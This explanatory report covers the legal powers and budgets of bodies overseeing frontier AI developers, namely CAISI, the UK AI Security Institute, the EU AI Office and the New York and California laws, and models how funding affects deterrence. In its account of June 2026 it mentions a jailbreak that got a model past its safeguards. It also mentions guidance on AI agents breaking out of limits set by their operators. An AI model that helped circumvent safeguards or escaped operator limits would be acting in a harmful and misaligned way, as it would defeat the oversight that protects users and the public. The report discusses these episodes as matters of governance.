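# Legal mandate and funding design for regulators of frontier AI developers

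## What a regulator's legal powers and budget consist of

A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry. What it can do depends on its funding and its mandate, meaning the purposes, duties and powers that its statute sets out. Lawmakers often decide the two separately. In the US Congress, one set of committees handles the statutes that create agencies and another handles the bills that fund them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also lists clarity of role and funding as separate items among its seven principles for governing regulators. Mandate and funding are both current policy questions for AI because governments are still working out what kind of body, if any, should oversee the companies that build the most capable systems.

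### Frontier developers and the case for a specialised overseer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A statute needs a more precise threshold, which lawmakers usually base on training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable models, though any such figure may need revision as the industry changes.

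Ordinary law already applies to these companies and their customers. Identity fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not someone uses a chatbot to commit it. The argument for a specialised regulator is that general law tends to take effect too late and to focus on the wrong things. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a dangerous capability can appear in a model without anyone having predicted or noticed it, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models spread fast enough for people to get round the original safeguards. Some dangers lie in the company rather than in any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a foreign state might steal an algorithm that the company guarded badly, or an insider might sabotage its internal safety systems. Customers cannot see any of this, and neither can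 a banking or health regulator that looks only at how customers use the product.

How far this argument goes is debatable. Officials know less about the technology than the companies do, which is a reason to hire specialists but also to doubt that officials would know what to order. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that, for now, the main job of such a regime is to help policymakers and the public learn how large the risks are. Anderljung and colleagues go further and expect self-regulation to fall short, though they also warn against overregulation. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the case does not come only from the industry's critics. But the need for special expertise does not by itself require a new agency, since a unit inside an existing one could supply it.

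### Purposes, duties and powers

The purpose in a mandate is the goal that lawmakers set. For an AI regulator, it might be to reduce the risk of mass casualties from advanced models. Lawmakers can set a purpose and let the regulator decide how to pursue it. Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the goals of full employment and stable prices, and the bank chooses its own means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023). These goals do not give the bank powers that no statute provides, because an American agency may perform only functions for which it has some form of statutory authority (Saturno, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, 2023).

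A regulator's duties are what it must do, and its powers are what it may do or may compel others to do. The difference directly affects its costs. If the regulator has a duty to evaluate every new frontier model before release, the companies' release schedules determine its staff's workload. If it has only a power to evaluate models, its staff can pick the two or three that worry them most.

An imaginary case illustrates the main powers, in which a frontier developer has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. With a power to obtain information, the regulator can make the company hand over the results of its internal safety tests. With a power to make rules, it can require every frontier developer to run such tests and specify how. If it has a power to license, the company needs its permission before releasing the model. If the regulator's staff then discover that users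 can easily get the model to help with biological weapons, a power to order corrections lets them demand a repair by a fixed date, and a power to stop an activity lets them halt the release while they investigate. With a power to punish, the regulator can fine the company if it left the worst test results out of its file.

These powers depend on one another, because a rule that no one can enforce is only advice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding law does and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also notes that lawmakers can create a duty in a statute but leave its operation to later rules, so the duty may have little effect until those rules are written. Writing them takes time. In the United States, a regulator generally has to publish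 a draft, take public comments, give reasons for the final version and publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect (Government Accountability Office, *Federal User Fees*, 2015). Congress can then overturn the rule through a fast-track procedure. It had overturned 20 rules this way by August 2023, four of them from financial regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service.

To use each of these powers, a regulator also needs people who can do the work, such as reading test results and knowing what is missing from them. The regulator's capacity consists of its staff, expertise, computing power and secure facilities, all of which cost money every year.

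### Four questions about a budget

Four facts about a regulator's budget matter at least as much as its size: who pays, who sets the amount, how long the funding lasts, and what the regulator may spend it on.

A regulator's budget can come from general tax revenue or from the companies it supervises, which pay through user fees or assessments. A user fee is a charge for a particular service to a particular company. For example, an engine manufacturer pays the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to assess whether a new engine meets emission standards, and the EPA issues a certificate only after receiving payment. An assessment, or levy, is a compulsory charge that divides a regulator's general costs among the companies it oversees. In 2015, assessments on American tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the entire tobacco centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA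 calculated each company's share from excise tax data. Both examples come from a guide by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which calls both kinds of charge "regulatory user fees", so the word "fee" in American documents often means an assessment.

Income from fees rises and falls with the number of applications, whereas a regular assessment brings in a fairly predictable sum. An assessment can also pay for work that no single company asked for, as when the FDA spends tobacco money on educating the public about smoking, and this makes it closer to a tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* distinguishes charges that follow from a voluntary choice, such as entering a national park, from taxes, which are compulsory. An assessment that a company must pay to stay in business falls somewhere between the two.

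Lawmakers can set a regulator's fees in detail or leave them almost entirely to the regulator. GAO reported examples across this range in 2015. Congress set in law the fee each applicant paid to register a pesticide. For tobacco, it set the yearly total and a formula for dividing that total among classes of product. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, decided both the total and the rates itself. The OECD reports that roughly half of fee-funded regulators set the level of their fees themselves, and that many of the others propose a level for the legislature or the executive to approve.

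A cost-recovery rule requires fees and assessments to cover all or a stated share of the regulator's budget. It determines how taxpayers and companies split the bill but doesn't set the size of the budget. Suppose a regulator must recover all its costs from industry and the legislature cuts its budget from $100 million to $10 million. The companies then pay $10 million, which satisfies the rule, and the regulator has the same $10 million it would have had if taxpayers had funded it.

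In the United States, lawmakers usually grant public money for one year at a time, through a law called an appropriation. Protected funding reaches a regulator without a new vote each year, either because lawmakers granted it for several years or because the regulator may collect and spend its own charges. Such funding can shield a regulator from politically motivated cuts, as the OECD notes of multi-year funding. But it also gives elected officials less control over the regulator, which makes it less accountable to them, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the supervised companies might gain influence in their place. A regulator's drift towards serving those companies is called capture. Protected funding can still be inadequate, because lawmakers can cap it at a low figure and fee income can fall.

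Lawmakers can also limit what the regulator may spend its money on. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) explains that tight limits on the use of fees strengthen the legislature's control but make it harder for the agency to move resources when needs change. For example, an AI regulator whose fees could pay only for reviewing license applications could not use them to investigate an accident at a company that had not applied for a license. Lawmakers can also make one source of money depend on another. Under the law that GAO examined in 2015, the EPA could normally charge its pesticide fees only in years when Congress gave the pesticide office at least a set amount of public money. This condition makes it harder to replace public funding with industry fees.

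### Industry money and the annual vote

A regulator funded by the companies it oversees often still depends on the legislature, because the source of its money and the need for a yearly vote are separate choices. American financial regulators showed every combination in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The OCC charged banks and set its own budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, was also funded by charges to industry, but Congress voted on nearly all of its budget each year and the SEC then set its charges to match. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, received taxpayers' money by annual vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau drew on the central bank's revenue, up to a cap, and needed neither charges to companies nor a yearly vote.

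If a regulator needs a yearly vote of the legislature to spend the fees it charges, companies can pay in full and the regulator can still receive none of the money. The EPA's fees for certifying engines went into a special fund, along with some other receipts. EPA officials told GAO that Congress had never released money from that fund for the engine programme and had paid for the work out of ordinary appropriations instead. At the end of the 2014 fiscal year, the fund held $370 million that the agency could not spend.

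### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and may name a sum for it, but releasing the money requires an appropriation. Newspaper reports of "a $100 million agency" regularly leave out this distinction.

Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator, requires it to evaluate every frontier model before release, and authorizes $100 million a year for that work. The regulator has no money until Congress also passes a spending bill. The $100 million is a ceiling within Congress's own procedure, because members can object to spending above it, but Congress can appropriate far less. According to Saturno, this is true even when the authorization is for "not less than" a certain amount. Some months later, Congress appropriates $10 million. If one evaluation costs $1 million and developers release forty models that year, the regulator can evaluate only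 ten, with nothing left for inspections, rule-writing or lawyers.

The regulator still has a legal duty to evaluate the other thirty. Saturno cites an 1886 Supreme Court case for the principle that Congress does not repeal a statutory duty merely by failing to appropriate enough money for it. The regulator now has an unfunded duty, meaning a legal duty that lawmakers have not adequately funded. Congress can go further and forbid the regulator to spend anything on evaluations. The duty would then remain in law, but the regulator could not legally carry it out, even with money from another account, because an agency generally has no discretion to use money meant for other purposes on an activity that Congress has declined to fund.

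An agency with an appropriation but no current authorization can still pay salaries. The CFTC's latest authorization expired in 2013 and the SEC's in 2015, and both still had appropriations in 2023. Such an appropriation may break House or Senate rules, but it is valid once Congress has passed it.

### Powers and money together

A regulator can have strong legal powers but an inadequate budget, or the reverse. In the table below, "ample" means enough for the regulator's duties. For example, $10 million might be plenty for an office that publishes guidance but far too little for one that must evaluate every frontier model.

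| | Ample money | Scarce money |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong powers** | The regulator can check what developers report and act on what it finds. | Powers go unused. Staff take the companies' reports on trust, evaluate a few models and leave legal duties undone. |
| **Weak powers** | Experts study whatever the companies agree to show them. When they find a danger they can advise or publish, and a company can carry on regardless. | The office collects voluntary promises that it can neither check nor enforce, while the public may believe that someone is in charge. |

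## The powers and money of today's AI oversight bodies

At the end of 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests frontier models, but neither can compel a developer to do anything. The European Union has given its AI Office legal powers over such models. New York has created an office that will charge developers for its costs, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four bodies existed before 2023.

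### CAISI's work and legal status

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US government office that examines frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. No statute creates the office, so the administration could rename it twice without asking Congress.

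For the same reason, CAISI has tasks but no statutory duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists the main tasks. CAISI's staff test companies' frontier models under voluntary agreements and give the companies feedback. They also test foreign models and, in theory, coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. CAISI has no compulsory powers, so it cannot demand a model, a test result or a repair. Nobody in the federal government or at a frontier developer is legally required to act on its findings.

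An office on this footing depends heavily on the goodwill of the administration. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has doubled as acting director since then, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI did still issue guidance in October, when it and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of the limits their operators have set. One of the practices is to notify the government.

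The office may also be moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would transfer there and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A month later, two former officials told AP that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the office's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since findings may reach decision-makers faster while the public sees none of them.

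### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is at most about a twentieth of the cost of a single frontier system, based on Ball and Ramakrishnan's range. All of the money comes from taxpayers through NIST's annual appropriation, and none comes from developers. In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research ("no less than" $55 million) but only a maximum for CAISI's share of it ("up to" $10 million), Federal Budget IQ reported.

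Transformer puts the money available to CAISI in 2026 at about $15 million. This includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for technology projects. A loan like this adds money for a year or two but leaves CAISI's base budget at $10 million.

CAISI is small but employs some well-regarded specialists. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Hiring more such people is hard because they can easily earn more in private companies. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed to bring talented people into government for "tours of duty" and that this would take resources, FedScoop reported. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, though CAISI is easier for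 a company to welcome because it has no compulsory powers.

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for the July hearing, about $11 million of the increase would pay for more evaluation of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would go to researching frontier models and publishing evaluations. The request also includes 34 new posts for AI work at NIST. The administration sent the request in April, two months before it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

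*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials, gives a slightly different figure, with CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from a $0.947 million adjustment to the 2026 base. If both the $11 million starting point and the $17 million increase include that adjustment, the presentation counts it twice.

Congress had not granted either amount by late November. The House's draft spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, close to what the administration requested, and CAISI's increase would have to come out of that smaller total. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law was funding military construction programmes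 until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If NIST's money follows the same formula, as it usually would, CAISI entered fiscal 2027 on about $10 million a year, the figure AP also gave in November. Another stopgap was possible after 11 December, according to Neenan's *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (2026).

A House bill would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), though an authorization does not itself provide any money. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what form their work on AI would take.

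### The review order and export controls of June 2026

The US government has ways to stop a frontier model, but they lie outside CAISI. It used one in June 2026, about two weeks after announcing that its reviews of new models would be voluntary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Early in the month, President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit their models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Developers had no legal obligation to comply. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design classified tests in consultation with other agencies.

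The chief executive of Amazon then reportedly told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) in Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify pulling the models from everyone. The administration responded by placing both models under export controls.

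Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic said that it could not identify and block foreign users, or foreign nationals working for its customers, in real time, so it shut off public access to both models worldwide. The export restriction therefore had the effect of a recall, because American customers also lost access, although such controls do not on their face apply to them.

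The recall lasted about two weeks. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to meet its commitments.

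The export controls gave the government some of the powers that a specialised regulator might hold. It could stop an activity and, by threatening to keep the stop in place, had some power to obtain a correction. But the controls came without a published safety standard, so Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger or end them. They were also too broad for the problem. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the harm to its business, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, complained that the government's rules for approving a model "change constantly" and that even the administration did not know what they were. He was about to join OpenAI, which had its own interest in those rules.

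Supporters of the decision can fairly point to its speed in an emergency, since the government obtained a repair within weeks and a new statute would have taken months or years. CAISI, the government's own testing body, appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

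The threat of such controls may also have made voluntary requests harder to refuse. Near the end of June, the White House had just used a legal power against OpenAI's competitor when it asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI had not planned to do this, but it agreed without the White House having to use a legal power. Lau and colleagues quote a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was not the company's preferred way to release a model.

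Funding within the Commerce Department is divided the same way. The Senate's draft spending bill for fiscal 2027 would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 41 times CAISI's current allocation. The bureau's budget also covers controls on many other products, from computer chips to machine tools, so the sum doesn't measure what Washington spends on controlling AI models. Still, CAISI tests models without legal powers or a large budget, while the bureau, which has both, has little to do with testing.

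### The UK AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no statutory duties or powers, but it has far more money. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff study the risks of advanced AI and test models that companies choose to share, often before release. The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch.

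British taxpayers fund the institute through the department's budget. In 2025 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year. Two comparisons with CAISI, its American counterpart, are consistent with that figure. AP reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the institute's budget, which implies some $80 million. Transformer, which includes a loan in CAISI's funding, reports that the institute gets almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million.

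The institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff. It reported over 100 technical employees in 2025, and that year it advertised pay of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical recruits. That pay combined a civil-service salary with a separate technical allowance, so the institute can pay specialists above the normal rates for their grade without changing pay rules across the civil service.

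Companies' safety documents give some idea of what this money buys. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Developers evidently let UK AISI look closely enough to find real faults. The reports are weaker evidence about CAISI, because each company decides which outside findings to publish and some of CAISI's work touches on national security.

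UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which has responsibilities of its own. These links give UK AISI a way to influence government decisions with its findings that CAISI seems to lack, even though both bodies depend on companies' consent. A larger budget has made voluntary testing more productive, but it has not settled what happens when a company says no, as Anthropic did in June to a government that had a legal power in reserve.

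### The EU AI Office

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, starts with legal duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must all keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

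The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Companies' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, which gave companies a year to adapt. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

Since August 2026 the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and other information. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's ordinary programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are most of the powers in the imaginary case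 of a developer about to release a dangerous model. The main one missing is licensing, because a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch.

A provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which could include a young developer that has raised a lot of investment but sold little.

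The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency, so it is funded from the EU budget and its staff work under EU employment rules. The Act places no levy on developers. In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Only some of them supervise general-purpose models, because the office also supports AI research and encourages businesses to adopt the technology. In its first recruitment round, in 2024, the Commission hired technology specialists as contract staff on fixed EU pay scales, so it cannot freely raise their salaries to compete with AI developers, whose engineers are among the best paid in the world.

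The Act makes national authorities responsible for many uses of AI, such as recruitment software. A separate provision, Article 70, obliges each member state to give them "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on whether those resources are adequate. However, the Act sets no minimum budget, and the government that sets the budget also writes the report on it. Article 70 gives the Commission grounds to complain about an under-resourced authority but provides no funding itself.

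### New York, California and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act creates a new regulator and provides a source of funding for it. The regulator is an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can write more detailed rules and will publish an annual report. The state's attorney general, who heads a different department, can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

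Those penalties are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Unlike EU law, the Act also provides no power to order a model off the market. Its main strength is that the office can make rules specifying what developers have to disclose.

Large developers pay for the office through pro rata (proportional) assessments. Placing the office in the Department of Financial Services makes this easier, because the department already charges the industries it supervises in a similar way. The legislature still decides how much of the developers' money the office may spend, because New York's constitution forbids payments from any state fund without an appropriation. The department's staff are state employees, so a new AI specialist there would have to accept a public salary even though AI companies cover the cost.

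California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025 without creating a new regulator. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't charge developers a fee, so both offices must fund this work from their ordinary public budgets, alongside their other duties. The Act's provision for a planned public computing centre takes effect only once lawmakers appropriate money for it, but the Act puts no such condition on enforcement.

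Illinois also has a law on frontier AI safety. A draft federal bill that Lau and colleagues describe would suspend all three states' laws on model development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, the bill could suspend the duties that New York's new office exists to enforce.

### The bodies compared

The table shows the position at the end of 2026, except for the New York entry, which describes what the state's law provides from 1 January 2027.

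| Body | Main tasks or duties | Compulsory powers | Annual budget and payer | Staff and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI (United States)** | Tests American and foreign models and issues guidance; no duties in statute | None | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a loan; federal taxpayers | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff; federal pay |
| **UK AISI** | Tests models and studies risks; no duties in statute | None | £66 million (2025 figure); British taxpayers | Over 100 technical staff in 2025; civil-service pay plus a technical allowance |
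| **EU AI Office** | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections or withdrawal, and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Part of the European Commission's budget; EU budget | More than 125 in 2025, for all of its work; EU pay scales |
| **New York's office** | Receives developers' reports and publishes an annual report | Can make rules; the attorney general can seek penalties of $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on yearly appropriation; large developers pay through assessments | State employees; state pay |
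| **California's existing offices** | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; attorney general enforces the law | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | No charge on developers; state taxpayers | State employees; state pay |

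## How a budget changes what legal powers can achieve

A company that is tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, give the usual condition for deterrence, which is that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from the breach:

p × F > G

p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and makes the company pay, F is the fine, and G is the company's gain from the breach. The statute sets the maximum F, while the budget largely determines p because it pays for the people who inspect companies, read test results and take cases to court.

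### An invented example

Suppose ten frontier developers must each run a safety test before releasing a model, and one of them would gain $50 million by skipping it and launching sooner. The regulator inspects developers at random. An inspection always reveals a skipped test, and nobody would find out otherwise.

Skipping the test saves the developer $50 million. If the statute allows only a single fine of $1 million, the developer still gains $49 million by skipping the test, even when the regulator inspects all ten companies. If the statute instead allows a fine of $1 million a day and the breach lasts 90 days, the total is $90 million, which deters the developer if the chance of detection is higher than 50/90, or about 56%.

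| Developers inspected | Expected fine if the statute allows $1 million once | Expected fine if the statute allows $1 million a day for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | $0.4 million | $36 million |
| 6 of 10 | $0.6 million | $54 million |
| 10 of 10 | $1 million | $90 million |

More money for inspectors adds no deterrence under the single fine, because the statute is the constraint. Under the daily fine, the constraint is the budget, which pays for four inspections when six would be enough to make the developer run the test.

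Lawmakers could also make up for a small budget by raising the fine. If the daily fine ran for 180 days, inspecting three developers would be enough. A higher fine costs nothing to enact, but it works only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and one that faces a very large fine will spend heavily on lawyers. If the regulator wins only 80% of its cases, six inspections give a 48% chance of making the developer pay, and the expected fine under the 90-day rule falls to about $43 million. The regulator then has to inspect seven developers, and it needs a legal team as well as inspectors.

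The same arithmetic applies to the fines in existing AI laws. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. If the Commission imposed the full amount, the fine would outweigh a gain of €50 million as long as the chance of detection were above about 8%. A young developer with little turnover can be fined at most €15 million, which would not outweigh that gain however many inspectors there were. New York's penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if detection were certain, they would exceed a gain of $50 million only if a court counted the conduct as at least 18 violations.

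### What the arithmetic leaves out

Exposure can cost a company more than the fine. Jackson and Roe cite research finding that American companies often lost more in business after an enforcement action than they paid in penalties. If the developer in the example would lose $60 million in sales once customers learned of the skipped test, even the single $1 million fine would deter it when the chance of detection was above 82%. A regulator with small fines but the power to publish its findings may therefore achieve more than the formula implies. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A company's trading partners have an obvious interest in honest accounts, but a chatbot's customers may care less about a test that mainly protects other people.

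Private lawsuits also add to the expected loss. Jackson and Roe doubt that these suits do much to discipline American companies, because the people responsible can usually pass the cost on to shareholders. But they also cite evidence that private suits become much more likely once the SEC, the American securities regulator, has brought a case. If the same happened in AI, a larger enforcement budget would give companies more reason to fear both the regulator and private lawsuits.

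Some companies cooperate without any threat. Developers share models with UK AISI, for example, which has money but no compulsory powers. Regulators can also do better than choosing cases at random. Jackson and Roe note that a small agency can deter well if its staff pick cases carefully and impose severe penalties. The formula also covers only fines. An order to halt a release works even on a company that is willing to pay a fine, but the regulator needs staff to find out that there is something to halt.

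### Why weak agencies receive fewer powers

Lawmakers decide which powers to grant an agency partly by what they expect it to do with them. Huber and McCarty (2004) argue in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* that officials in a low-capacity agency have less incentive to comply with legislation, which makes it harder for politicians to get the actions they want. *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, a related book chapter by Huber and McCarty, models how this affects the decision to pass a law.

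The model's three players are a legislature, a president and a bureaucrat. Each has a preferred point on a single policy scale, which for AI might be how strictly to test new AI models. A player's loss grows with the square of the distance between that point and the outcome. The legislature can pass a law setting a range of permitted outcomes, and the president can accept or veto it. Without a new law, existing policy continues.

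If the law passes, the bureaucrat aims at a point on the scale but misses by a random amount of up to Ω (omega) in either direction, with small misses more likely than large ones. Ω measures incapacity, which might come from incompetence, corruption or subordinates who ignore instructions. If the outcome falls outside the permitted range, the legislature catches the bureaucrat with probability γ (gamma), and the bureaucrat then incurs a penalty δ (delta). Politicians see only the outcome, so a bureaucrat can break the law by accident or comply with it by luck. Other institutions can also change the outcome, moving it to the legislature's preferred point with probability γ and to the president's with probability β (beta).

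Low capacity makes a new law less valuable in two ways. The simpler one is that outcomes scatter around whatever the bureaucrat aims at, which costs each player Ω²/6 on average. The other is what Huber and McCarty call a compliance effect. A bureaucrat with good aim can greatly reduce the risk of punishment by aiming a little closer to what the law requires. One with poor aim will often miss anyway, so a change of aim barely alters the risk, and there is less reason to aim at anything other than the bureaucrat's own preference. When the expected punishment γδ is small enough relative to Ω², the furthest that any law can draw the bureaucrat away from that preference is:

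γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

Doubling Ω halves this distance and quadruples the average cost of errors.

An invented example shows how this can stop a law from passing. On a 0-to-100 scale of strictness, current policy is at 25, the legislature and the president both prefer 40, and the bureaucrat prefers 60. Suppose that errors reach at most 20 points and that a law can then move the bureaucrat 10 points, to 50. Ignoring cases in which another institution changes the outcome, the legislature's expected loss under the new law is 10² plus 20²/6, or about 167. Its loss under current policy is 15², or 225, so it passes the law. If errors reach 40 points, a law can move the bureaucrat only 5 points, to 55. The expected loss rises to 15² plus 40²/6, or about 492, and the legislature keeps the current policy, even though all three players would like stricter testing.

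According to the chapter, lawmakers who legislate anyway have to leave a weak agency more discretion, which makes the law worth less to them. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* adds that politicians can become trapped, because low capacity also gives them little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts. A small AI office could end up in a similar position. Legislators would have little reason to give it powers, and without powers it would have a weaker claim to a larger budget.

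The chapter does not test this theoretical result on data. The model assumes that a bureaucrat's errors are as likely to be too strict as too lax, which fits AI regulation poorly because an understaffed inspectorate will mostly err by missing things. The model also treats capacity as the ability to hit a target. *Beyond State Capacity* (Williams 2020) points out that capacity is only an agency's potential and that what the agency does usually differs from it, so money can pay for staff who then do little.

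### Evidence from securities regulators

Financial regulation offers the best data on whether a regulator's resources matter, because many countries have similar regulators with very different budgets. Early research measured only the regulators' legal powers. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer concluded in 2006 that public enforcement had a negligible effect on the development of capital markets, while rules that let investors sue helped, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024).

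Jackson and Roe suspected that formal powers were the wrong measure. They collected data on securities regulators' staff per capita in 38 countries and budgets relative to GDP in 34. Powers and resources often did not match. France's regulator scored well above average for formal powers but had a budget of $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the mean. The Dutch regulator had slightly below-average powers but well above-average resources.

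The two researchers then tested whether regulators' resources or formal powers better predicted the size of a country's stock market, measured by total value, trading volume, number of domestic companies and new listings. Resources were statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, and the index of formal powers in 3 of 12. For an average country, a budget one standard deviation higher went with a stock market nearly twice as big relative to GDP. The results weakened when the researchers limited the influence of outliers such as Hong Kong, which has a very large market and a well-funded regulator. Resources were then significant in 71% of tests under one method and 50% under another.

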